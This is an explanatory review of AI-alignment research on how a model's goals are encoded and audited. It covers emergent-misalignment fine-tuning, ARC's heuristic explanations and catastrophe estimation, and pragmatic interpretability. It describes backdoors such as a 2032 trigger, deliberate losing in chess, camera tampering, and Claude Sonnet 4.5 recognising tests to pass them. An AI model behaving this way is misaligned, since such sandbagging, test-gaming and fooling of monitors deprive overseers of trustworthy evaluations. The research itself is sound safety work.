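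The model then seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice, and it stayed well behaved when the researchers trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of this rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. The results of such experiments clearly depend on superficial features of the data, so a small update can change behaviour without changing something as deep as a goal.

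Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code using adapters of different ranks, and sampled 800 answers at each rank. The smallest change, a rank-1 adapter, produced the highest share of misaligned answers, 10.4%. The share fell to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% when they retrained all the weights.

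Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the model already has an internal direction corresponding to a malicious character. On this account, a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens the character, who writes insecure code among other things. A larger adapter can learn the skill without strengthening the character. As evidence, they detected the direction in the model before post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also took such a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its original pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

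This is close to what the pointer view predicts, since training reused something the model already had when the alternative would have taken too much room to write out. But the effect didn't appear in the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training on harmful medical advice also made about 22% of the larger model's answers misaligned even when the researchers retrained every weight, so a broad change doesn't always come from a lack of room. And when they steered a model away from the malicious direction while training it on that advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%, so that direction alone evidently doesn't control the character.

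Preferences can also pass between copies of a model, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They instructed a model to love an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything connected with the animal. A fresh copy fine-tuned on the sequences often acquired the same preference. Most of the effect came from a single vector, a list of numbers added to the network's internal activity. Undoing the change along that vector's direction removed over half of the preference.

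Across 16 animals, the preferences that passed to the copy were mostly those that a vector could induce in the model without training. Where the vector had no effect, as with raccoons and giraffes, the copy didn't learn the preference. The vectors were also specific to a model. A vector from the open model OLMo made predictions of Qwen's number sequences worse. A pointer works only in the system whose concepts it refers to, so an auditor who found one would need to understand that particular system's concepts.

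*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports a larger shift from one vector. The vector is the average difference in activity at one layer between Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and a fine-tuned copy. Adding it to the original model raised the rate at which the model followed cues in the prompt from 0.18 to about 0.87. A random vector of similar size had no effect. Only about a third of the test questions overlapped with those used to compute the vector, and these matched only in their wording without the cue.

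### How many bits a pointer might take

Skills can need even smaller changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes). Their method uses fixed random matrices and patterns extracted from the network's own weights, and the 13 numbers only control how these are combined. They trained the numbers with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Training 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions instead gave only 83%, perhaps because the model then has to absorb irrelevant details of each solution. Larger models needed smaller updates.

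The gain may overstate how much mathematics the model learned. Another evaluation the paper cites put the untrained model at 88%, so part of the improvement could come from answering in the expected form. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained vectors matched full fine-tuning on most reasoning tests. It interprets this as the vectors amplifying abilities the model already had, but it assumes from the start that a vector can't create new ones.

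Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, estimated conditional description length directly. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. The program can include a compressed prompt, compressed training data or an adapter. On the same kind of school mathematics, the models they tested scored below 30% unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits brought the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For following instructions, which is closer to a disposition, the best scores required programs of slightly more than ten million bits.

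At 16 bits per number, these results and Carlsmith's estimates compare as follows:

| What the bits specify | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| One concept among 2⁵⁰ (Carlsmith) | 50 |
| Thirteen numbers that improve mathematics scores (Morris and colleagues) | 208 |
| A program that improves mathematics scores (Vergara-Browne and colleagues) | 4,358 |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B (*Many Biases, One Circuit*) | 66,000 |
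| A program for the best instruction-following (Vergara-Browne and colleagues) | 10 million |
| A full copy of a concept such as honesty (Carlsmith) | 16 million |
| Rank-1 adapters throughout an 8-billion-parameter model (Morris and colleagues) | 48 million |

The last row shows that "rank 1" can still mean millions of trainable numbers. The measured sizes are upper limits, because a shorter program or a compressed version of the same vector might work equally well. They also leave out shared machinery, such as the software libraries that the programs call.

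The high figure for instruction-following applies to models that have only been pretrained. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that, after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference, although the post-training data had included material for the same tests. The length of a pointer therefore depends on how accessible earlier training has made what it points to.

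These experiments changed how often a model gives a certain kind of answer, which isn't the same as giving it an objective to pursue across situations, and none of them found a goal slot. They are good evidence that a small change can activate a lot of existing structure, and weaker evidence that a superhuman system's goal will be short. They also suggest a practical difficulty for auditors, who could read 26 bytes quickly but would struggle to find them among billions of parameters.

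### Published documents as pointers

AI companies already describe what they want in ordinary English documents that rely heavily on what the reader already knows. Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. A 20,000-word document of this kind would take up about a million bits as plain text, and a person could read it in under an hour and a half. A language model could compress it to far fewer bits by predicting each word from the ones before.

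Those bits spell out very little of what the document requires. A request to be honest doesn't explain what beliefs are, how a true statement can mislead, or why a surprise party isn't a betrayal. Readers have to supply all of that themselves, so someone who knew English grammar but nothing about people could do almost nothing with the text.

Naming familiar concepts is not always enough to specify a goal. The concepts can conflict, for instance when honesty would be unkind or when a user's instruction goes against the company's, so developers also explain which should take priority. Even a goal that relies on what the system already knows may therefore need many pages, though people can still read and debate that much text.

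People can read the document to learn which goal the developers want. But a network trained on it may have learned a different goal, and its concept of honesty may differ from that of human readers.

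## The view that an explanation may be as long as the network if machines can use it

Finding out which goal training has produced requires looking inside the network. ARC, founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, wants a program to do this work. It also wants the explanation of the network to be complete, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* accepts that such an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The program would use the explanation to calculate, for example, the probability that the network causes a catastrophe. Most interpretability researchers instead look for an explanation that people can understand, even if it covers only part of a network.

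If this works, people won't need to read the explanation themselves, but they will still need to understand the question they ask the program and their reasons for believing its answer.

### Explaining without proving

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that mathematical proofs, the obvious kind of explanation for a machine to use, won't work for large networks. It discusses an experiment in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small network to pick the largest of several numbers and then proved lower limits on its accuracy. Running every possible input through the network proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is very long. Proofs that used the network's structure were shorter but guaranteed a lower accuracy. A proof has to allow for the worst way the parts of a network could interact, even if most of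 those interactions make no difference in practice.

It is also hard to prove that something has no pattern. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because they know of no reason for the digits to favour one value over another, but they could not prove it when ARC wrote.

ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. The argument gives a best estimate by treating quantities as unrelated except where someone has pointed out a connection, and the estimate changes if more structure is found. Number theorists reason about twin primes in this way. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 are independent, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². The sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite, so there should be infinitely many such pairs. The same argument wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes n and n + 1.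 One of any two consecutive numbers is even, and taking this into account reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3.

ARC also uses the example of the Liouville function λ(n), which is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If its values behaved like independent coin tosses, their sum up to N would usually be around √N. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, is equivalent to the claim that this sum grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε) for any positive ε. The coin-toss argument, which takes only a few lines, therefore predicted the result that a proof of 17 million lines confirmed in November 2026. The proof also ruled out a hidden pattern in the values, which the coin-toss argument could not do.

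### Surprise accounting

A program that searches for explanations needs a way to score them. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of behaviour it leaves unexplained.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves, each containing seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could just as well have been FALSE, so the behaviour amounts to 256 bits of surprise.

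Someone might notice that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise instead of one. The total falls to 1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits.

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. At each of the eight places where inputs enter, exactly one half of the circuit has a NOT. At each of the seven corresponding places further on, either both halves have one or neither does. Recording this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves' results tend to disagree (their correlation is −0.125), which raises the chance of a TRUE output to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The new total is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125), or about 107.17 bits.

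Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, which takes another seven bits to state. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, and a statement or its negation is always true.

| What the explanation mentions | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
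| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The circuit's designer had generated one half at random and built the other as its negation, so there was nothing more to find. "It always outputs TRUE" is a shorter description of the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. For a network that has memorised some facts, a lookup table may be a good explanation if nothing else scores better.

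The table also shows why automatic search could be hard. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates improved the score by less than a tenth of a bit, and it was useful only when combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates. A search that keeps only clear improvements might have stopped at 107 bits.

### The no-coincidence principle

That circuit has a short explanation because someone built it to have one. ARC assumes, much more generally, that whenever a computation does something extremely unlikely according to a simple heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason for it. In the right formal language, the reason should not take much longer to state than the fact. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, a phrase from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

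Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) takes its evidence from the history of mathematics and physics. Someone simulates billiard balls and finds that they collect at one side of the table, or expects a search algorithm to succeed 1% of the time and sees it succeed 99%. In essentially every such case, Christiano writes, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it from the dynamics. Machine learning is the exception. Nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works and calculate from that how often it will solve randomly generated mathematics problems, so people have to run it and count the successes.

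David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reports that the team tried the principle on many famous theorems and nearly always found a simple heuristic argument. When he wrote in 2025, ARC had no such argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every size divisible by four there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but ARC had to hold that either it was false or everyone had missed the explanation.

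The record is also a biased sample. Theorems tend to become famous after someone has made sense of them, and mathematicians drop many odd facts that lead to no further results. A network trained on trillions of words may contain many such facts.

### Matching sampling

The principle does not specify how accurate an explanation's predictions must be. In 2025 ARC adopted random sampling as its standard. Random sampling runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. ARC's *AlgZoo* summarises the organisation's matching sampling principle as the conjecture that a "mechanistic" method, given suitable advice, can do at least as well as sampling for any amount of computation.

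More exactly, let M_θ be a network with parameters θ. ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of θ, which makes G accurate. G may run for about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and its error must satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

Here x is a random input, and the right-hand side is the average squared error that sampling would have with the same number of runs. Without the extra input c, the context, π could simply contain the answer. Because c is random and π has to be fixed before c is drawn, π must describe structure that helps with many different questions.

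ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs of n bits. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason to think the other outputs resemble those hundred. This caution makes sense if the network might be behaving well because it can tell that people are testing it, though it looks perverse otherwise. The estimate should rise to 1 only if π gives a reason for the network to output 1 on every input.

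ARC argues that such a cautious method can still compete with sampling, because any stable difference from the rough estimate must have an explanation. Suppose a circuit with a hundred input bits outputs 1 for 49% of inputs where the rough analysis predicts 50%. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, π can describe the correlation. If the 49% is a fluke and only the first ten bits affect the output, π can specify that the other ninety don't matter, and G can check all 1,024 combinations of the first ten.

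An estimator that uses structure can also need far fewer runs than sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. An estimator that uses the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

In 2026 Christiano said that for a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that supports answers to typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need another n bits of advice. The explanation would omit unstructured fine details, and the estimator would work them out as needed, getting more of them right the longer it ran.

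### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it. In a version of the conjecture that ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm monitors training and builds π alongside the network, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If this doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider the extra cost small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

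ARC uses an idea from cryptography to argue against waiting until a network is trained before analysing it. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, no one can feasibly work out which of them a scrambled copy came from. ARC infers that a network's weights could in principle conceal everything about the algorithm inside except its behaviour. In that case, no analyst could feasibly recover the algorithm from the finished weights.

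Someone who watches training can record each piece of structure as it appears, so the explanation should include every fact the network learns. ARC imagines a network that has learned that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but ruin the ozone layer. People who don't know about the ozone layer might approve a plan to use the chemicals, but an estimate based on everything the network had learned would reflect the danger.

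Obfuscation is a worst case, and nobody has shown that ordinary training scrambles a network this badly. But if ARC is right to plan for it, an outsider who gets only the weights may be unable to audit the network. Matolcsi raises the related problem that if a company keeps adapting a base model it trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask it to train a new one from scratch.

### Estimating rare catastrophes

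Developers could use the estimator to train a network against failures they have never observed. They would build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of language models that investigates each output at length. Then they would search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe, estimate the probability of catastrophe on those inputs, and adjust the network to reduce it.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a network that behaves normally unless it detects that the year is 2032, in which case it does something completely different. Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable network may detect other inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. Testers don't know who will be president in 2032, so they could fill in that name and other details at random, but a convincing combination might come up too rarely to appear in any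 test. An estimator that works from the network's internals could detect that three neurons firing together would trigger the behaviour, and calculate how often that would happen.

This is still mostly a plan. In Hilton's experiments on small language models, the best black-box methods did better than those that used the network's internals. However, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports beating sampling on networks with random weights, especially for rare events.

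People would use the estimator to learn about a goal through its consequences, because the estimator would not identify the goal in words. When a commenter asked how it could reveal that a chess program was losing on purpose, Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in its output. People would ask how likely the program was to win a particular game, and the answer would be lower in games it was losing on purpose. To look for a takeover attempt, they would ask how likely they were to find something that looked horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and the probability should spike when an attempt began. They would have to ask about the right consequences.

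### Two bets with different odds

According to Christiano, the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can train a network, it can also find the explanation. He gives the second less than even odds. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* also identified the search for explanations as the step most likely to fail.

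Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically for models trained on real-world data and answering questions that sampling can't. Matolcsi, who left ARC because he had become sceptical, puts the probability at roughly zero.

Christiano thinks the approach is still worth trying because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He thinks ARC's work, including its smaller contributions, might reduce a 20% risk to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

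### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network has learned from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The full reason includes an election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network, so an explanation has to include the pattern as a brute fact. But if that is allowed, "the model behaves nicely when asked to" might also be allowed as a brute fact, and a deceptive model would pass the check. Matolcsi saw no principled way to allow the first and exclude the second.

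In 2025 ARC expected to accept some facts about computations without explanation, for example that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC no longer expects this. A network's results follow from computation alone when the rules are fixed and the opponent is known, and ARC now wants to explain all of them. It would accept only facts about the outside world without explanation, and a learning process would favor the simplest ones that fit. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "the model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it as a fact about the data would require describing the whole model.

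This is a good answer as long as the language for describing the data cannot refer to the network. If it can, "discard any example on which this network behaves badly" takes only a few words, because it refers to the network instead of describing it. ARC would have to keep its account of the world separate from its account of the network, and Christiano says ARC has not yet tested whether it can. He thinks it could test this fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

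ARC is willing to learn about the world from samples because, data tampering aside, nobody has optimised the world to fool its observers. But training may well have optimised the network to look good to people.

Matolcsi also objected that the search for explanations could devote its computing time to theories the network never used. A network might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might then rediscover Newton's theory and run out of time before it reached anything to do with deception. Matolcsi thought ARC needed a way to explain only what the network had learned, but doubted that the idea made sense.

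Christiano replied that ARC no longer needs to choose. It now wants one explanation of everything the network has learned, whichever questions people later ask. ARC must still choose which facts about the outside world to model, and it would include whatever helps predict the network's performance in training. He acknowledges that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The replies in effect replace a conceptual problem with a technical one. This is progress because people can test whether a technical method works, but it also makes the agenda depend more on the bet that Christiano gives less than even odds.

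The objection most relevant to goals concerns explanations that cite them. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. They don't need to know which lorry brought the bread. An explanation of an AI's behaviour will probably need to cite goals and competence in the same way, since the world is full of people and other agents. But suppose an AI guards a diamond and counts as successful if cameras show the diamond in place. "It wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is good at getting what it wants" fully explains the picture, but is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that sells it and tampers with the cameras.

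Christiano addressed part of this. He agrees that if an AI builds another AI to do the job, neither people nor the first AI will be sure what the new one will do. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned system's successors will be aligned. He did not say how much, in general, an explanation may rely on goals. The example is a problem for anyone who hopes to audit a system by reading its goal, because an auditor could read this goal correctly and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault.

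### A proof that nobody has to read

Mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day.

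They did this without reading the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two short files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 support it. Sutherland (2026) confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof had no hidden extra assumptions.

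People were slower to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026) offers readers a 265-page guide in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The guide's draft of 22 November, the day after the certification, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The original proof was also far longer than the theorem needed. A version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it too.

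People do have to trust the checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that a small core program, the kernel, must approve every proof in Lean. In 2026 AI models became good at finding bugs in such programs, and some people wondered whether an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen any AI do this unprompted, but he wrote a checker with a proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false theorem. The communities used it on Alpöge's proof. They also ran their checks on an inert export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

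An AI can therefore write something far beyond what people can read and still give them excellent reason to believe its conclusion. ARC's plan is similar, with a huge explanation in place of the proof and an estimator in place of the checker, but its safeguards are weaker. A Lean checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, whereas ARC does not require its estimator to verify the explanation it receives. Suppose training tried many random networks and kept one whose average output was unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm could detect this during training and report it, but no short argument would prove it, so the estimator would have to accept the report without verifying it.

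ARC accepts this because a theorem about the explaining algorithm would guarantee accuracy on average over the randomness of training. People would then be trusting the algorithm that wrote the explanation and a theorem that nobody has yet proved. Unlike a valid proof, even a sound heuristic estimate could change if someone discovered more structure.

### What would take the place of the short statement?

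For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to understand only the claim that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½. Mathlib defines every term in that claim, and the definitions lead back to the axioms. The experts who vetted the claim did not need to know anything about Alpöge's proof.

An equally short statement about an AI might be "the probability that this system causes a catastrophe is below one in a billion". Anyone can read it, but Mathlib doesn't define "catastrophe". In ARC's simplest scheme, the definition comes from a detector, which may be a team of language models. The formal claim is then that the detector will almost never raise an alarm. ARC acknowledges that a system smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. An accurate estimate of the chance of an alarm could therefore understate the chance of a catastrophe.

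The short statement could be the goal, such as "this system is trying to help its users", but ARC's estimator works with well-defined quantities. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that even a complete description of a network's computation could not settle whether it serves people's intentions, because that also depends on who gave an instruction, what they meant by it, which permissions they had and how the action affects others. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another. The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower claims, for example that a system did not read data it had no right to read or take an irreversible step without confirmation.

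Narrow claims most closely match the mathematical case, since people can define them precisely and understand them without understanding the network. But they leave out most of what people mean by a good goal. ARC would like something broader, such as a score based on the user's own later judgement, but it has hardly begun to work out how to define one.

Christiano's question falls between the two. People could ask what they would find if they shut down every AI and investigated at the most incriminating moment. He thinks reliable answers to questions like this would give ARC most of what it wants, and that getting them would require solving the core difficulties of alignment. A system could still pass if it took over in a way that no investigation would uncover.

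To close that gap, the statement would have to refer to the diamond itself and not to what people might observe about it. Christiano suggests defining the diamond's presence as whatever causes the regularities in people's observations, such as the diamond appearing on several cameras at once. Another commenter asked how anyone would know that a mechanism labelled "diamond" tracked diamonds, and not pictures of diamonds or the habits of whoever labelled the training data. Christiano has some thoughts about why his approach should work, but he calls it far from a complete story.

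## The view that a partial account is enough for a safety judgement

ARC wants an estimator that can answer almost any question about a network. People who have to decide this month whether to release a model can't wait for that, and they may not need it. Their safety judgement, a decision that a system is safe enough for a stated use, rests on particular claims about the system. Many interpretability researchers now think a partial account can support those claims, even if nobody ever states the system's goal in full. Similarly, an anaesthetist clears patients for surgery without a complete theory of the human body, although patients have no reason to fool the tests and an AI might.

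### Four claims, from least to most demanding

How much people must understand depends on what they want to claim.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This behaviour has this cause | Changing the suspected cause changes the behaviour, and changing other things doesn't | The behaviour continues without the cause |
| The system has no hidden objective of a named kind | A search that would probably have found one | One such objective |
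| It will behave acceptably on a stated range of inputs | Tests or estimates that cover the range, including its rare cases | One unacceptable action within the range |
| Its exact objective is X | An account that explains its choices by X and leaves no room for a rival | Choices that sacrifice X for something else |

How much someone must understand about an AI that writes software depends on the claim they want to make. Explaining why it deleted a failing test requires understanding one episode. Ruling out a secret preference for its maker's products requires knowing how such a preference would show up and looking everywhere it might. Vouching for its behaviour on a company's code requires considering every source of bad behaviour, including mistakes that serve no goal. Saying that it wants exactly what its user intends also requires knowing what "intends" refers to inside the system.

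The order is only rough. If a system has few enough possible inputs, people can check its behaviour on every one without understanding how it works, as they could with ARC's circuit, which has 256 possible inputs. Knowing a system's exact objective also wouldn't guarantee acceptable behaviour, because a system with a good goal can still be incompetent. People can therefore decide whether to release a system based on the less demanding claims, without establishing its exact objective.

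The hardest step in this argument comes early, with the claim that the system has no hidden objective. That claim covers everything the system might do, and the evidence for it is mostly that people looked and found nothing. An explanation of one deletion is easier to check because it concerns something that has already happened, and an experiment can test it.

### Pragmatic and complete interpretability

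Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Neel Nanda leads, used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team stopped. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable "proxy task" on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. Proxy tasks include extracting a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model and predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

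The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the network's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. They had partly repaired the test while understanding very little of the network. Because the repair was only partial, the true rate could be higher than 8% by an unknown amount.

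Disappointing results also played a part. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity at a given moment into a short list of active features that people can try to label. The team measured progress by how closely the features reproduced the original activity, but nobody knew how close was close enough. On practical tasks the results were mostly poor. For example, the team expected classifiers built on these features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Another difficulty is that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes experiments on what each part does harder to interpret.

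The team doesn't rule out a complete understanding, but calls it one bet among several. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a network's activity. He also said that confidence in a system's safety should come from a portfolio of methods.

In the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that understanding matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model may or may not be scheming. Gao compares this to debugging, where printing a few values at a time gives programmers only a little information, which may be misleading, while a debugger shows them many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially on future systems unlike today's.

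Gao's evidence that the aim is feasible comes from small models. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be readable rather than decoding existing ones. Gao also reports that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests of an explanation.

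A commenter on Gao's post doubts that any person could fully understand an advanced AI, because the world is very detailed and the AI inherits much of that detail. Even a perfect answer to one question would require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. Someone might settle for an answer that is much more robust but not perfect, which the commenter would call pragmatic interpretability. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook agree that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, but they think safety requires understanding the whole.

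Some of the dispute is about how to do research. One reader of *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, so judging work by its expected usefulness discourages breakthroughs. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Whether a partial account can support a safety judgement depends instead on how well partial accounts do when people test them.

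### How to grade an explanation that leaves things out

An incomplete explanation can't be judged on completeness, and plausibility is a poor test of whether it is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two groups' explanations of how the same network performs the same algorithmic task. Both looked valid, but their mechanisms contradicted each other.

They assemble criteria from the philosophy of science. An explanation should be falsifiable and, other things equal, simple. Its accuracy is the probability it assigns to the observations its makers started from. Its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to observations they had not yet seen. It should also be hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves it. Formally, the explanation E is at a local maximum of

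log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc is accuracy and k is a measure of complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is ARC's surprise accounting with the sign reversed, and a search that makes only small improvements can get stuck here too.

Fruitfulness matters most for a safety judgement, because the judgement is about what the system will do next. Researchers can test an explanation's fruitfulness by changing the circumstances and checking whether someone with the explanation predicts the result better than someone without it. Without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether the explanation helped or the answer was obvious anyway.

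Gao favours a different test for circuits, replacing all activity outside the circuit with average values and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour.

Anthropic has also found a way to grade descriptions of a network's activity when nobody knows the right answer. In *Natural language autoencoders*, one copy of Claude describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the better the grade. Anthropic's researchers used this tool to find training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activity, but the description can still contain false statements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns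 that the describing model may invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor.

### Predicting the effect of an edit: the CHIVE study

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether such tools help with the least demanding claim, that a behaviour has a certain cause, in *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026). Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

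In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped those in between. The false claims were plausible because each came from a hypothesis that the investigator had considered worth testing.

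Another AI then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript. In the others it could also use a tool up to five times to read Gemma's internal activity. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activity. The scores below give the chance that the AI rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

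| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

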